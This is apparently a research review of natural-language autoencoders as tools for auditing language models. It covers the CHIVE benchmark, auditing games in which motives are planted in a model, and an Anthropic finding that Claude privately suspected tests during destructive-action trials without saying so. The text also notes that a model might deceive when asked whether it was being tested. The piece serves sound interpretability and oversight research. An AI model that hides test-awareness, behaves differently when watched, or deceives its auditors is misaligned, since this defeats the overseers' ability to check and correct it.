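In one of the NLA's successes, Gemma was asked for a small model to run a chatbot and recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot. The agent correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to reply in natural language would not change its recommendation.

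In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent reading them wrongly decided changing the default would make no difference. An agent that read only the conversation noticed the default and got the answer right.

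The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but not that the latter caused the former. For 479 claims in which the edit did affect the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly linked the two in only three. Weaker hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could work out from the conversation.

This may also explain why NLAs helped in the auditing game. A planted motive adds ideas to the activations that are unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models in a conversation about a recipe, and an auditor can look for them. When the cause is a parameter name, it is already in the prompt, so the auditor learns nothing new from a description that mentions it.

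CHIVE is limited to behaviour that an edit to the prompt can explain, and anyone who has the model can run that edit. Interpretability tools matter most when no such check exists. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but consider failure on questions with checkable answers a bad sign for questions without them. Their agents were also unable to change activations, a method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to test some of their NLA's descriptions.

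Supporters of NLAs could reply that the descriptions are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours from the original NLA study to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In at least 60% of attempts for each behaviour, the first three guesses included the cause that the NLA had suggested. In all ten attempts, one model's first three guesses included faulty training data as the reason Claude had answered some English questions in Russian. The researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the NLA's best-known discoveries seem to depend less on reading activations than they first appeared to.

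The same comparison would help where nobody can check the answer. Anthropic reports that in 16% of trials testing whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although it never mentioned any suspicion. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. But someone who read only the prompts could probably also tell many of the tests from real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that asking Claude afterwards whether it was being tested might work too, though they would trust its answer less if it had reason to deceive.

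### Stronger and weaker readers

How much a description adds also depends on who reads it. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge that a model has but does not report when asked. They chose three facts about a text that could help a model predict the next word: the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of someone writing in English.

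Qwen3-8B was asked for each fact in 32 wordings, given either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Since the descriptions came from its activations, Qwen3-8B seems to have held information that it could not use when it answered from the text.

Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. An auditor who only wanted to know when a book was written would therefore get more accurate answers by giving the text to Opus. The descriptions could still be useful to someone who wanted to know what Qwen3-8B itself had recognised, because a correct answer from Opus wouldn't show that.

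Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests concerned the model's behaviour instead of the text. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong one. A judge model read an NLA description and decided whether the square had caused Qwen3-8B's mistake. Neither a better NLA design nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest, citing CHIVE, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt.

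Karvonen and colleagues found a similar difference between readers when they trained models to explain their own behaviour in prose. The explanations helped weak models predict what an edit would do, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong models.

### From AI auditors to people

All the auditors in these NLA experiments were AI agents, and the descriptions could help people either more or less than they helped the agents. People may miss details in a long conversation that Opus would notice, which leaves more for a description to add. But people have much less time to read. In CHIVE, an agent could request NLA descriptions of 32 tokens in each of five calls. At about 500 tokens per description, that is 80,000 tokens, or roughly 60,000 words, for a single claim. A person reading 250 words a minute would need four hours to read them.

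Someone with less time would have to read selectively and could easily settle on a vivid but false detail. The experiments on advice suggest that people are vulnerable to this, since explanations often led them to accept an AI's wrong answers. Even among AI agents, the same NLA descriptions barely affected Opus and GPT-5.5 but made Gemini perform much worse, so there is little reason to assume that results for one kind of auditor will hold for another.

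A direct test would give human auditors the same conversations and equal time to find causes the researchers already know. Some auditors would have only the conversations, some would also have labels or NLA descriptions, and some would have descriptions in which the researchers had changed key claims. Results from the last group would show whether people check a fluent description against the conversation or just believe it.
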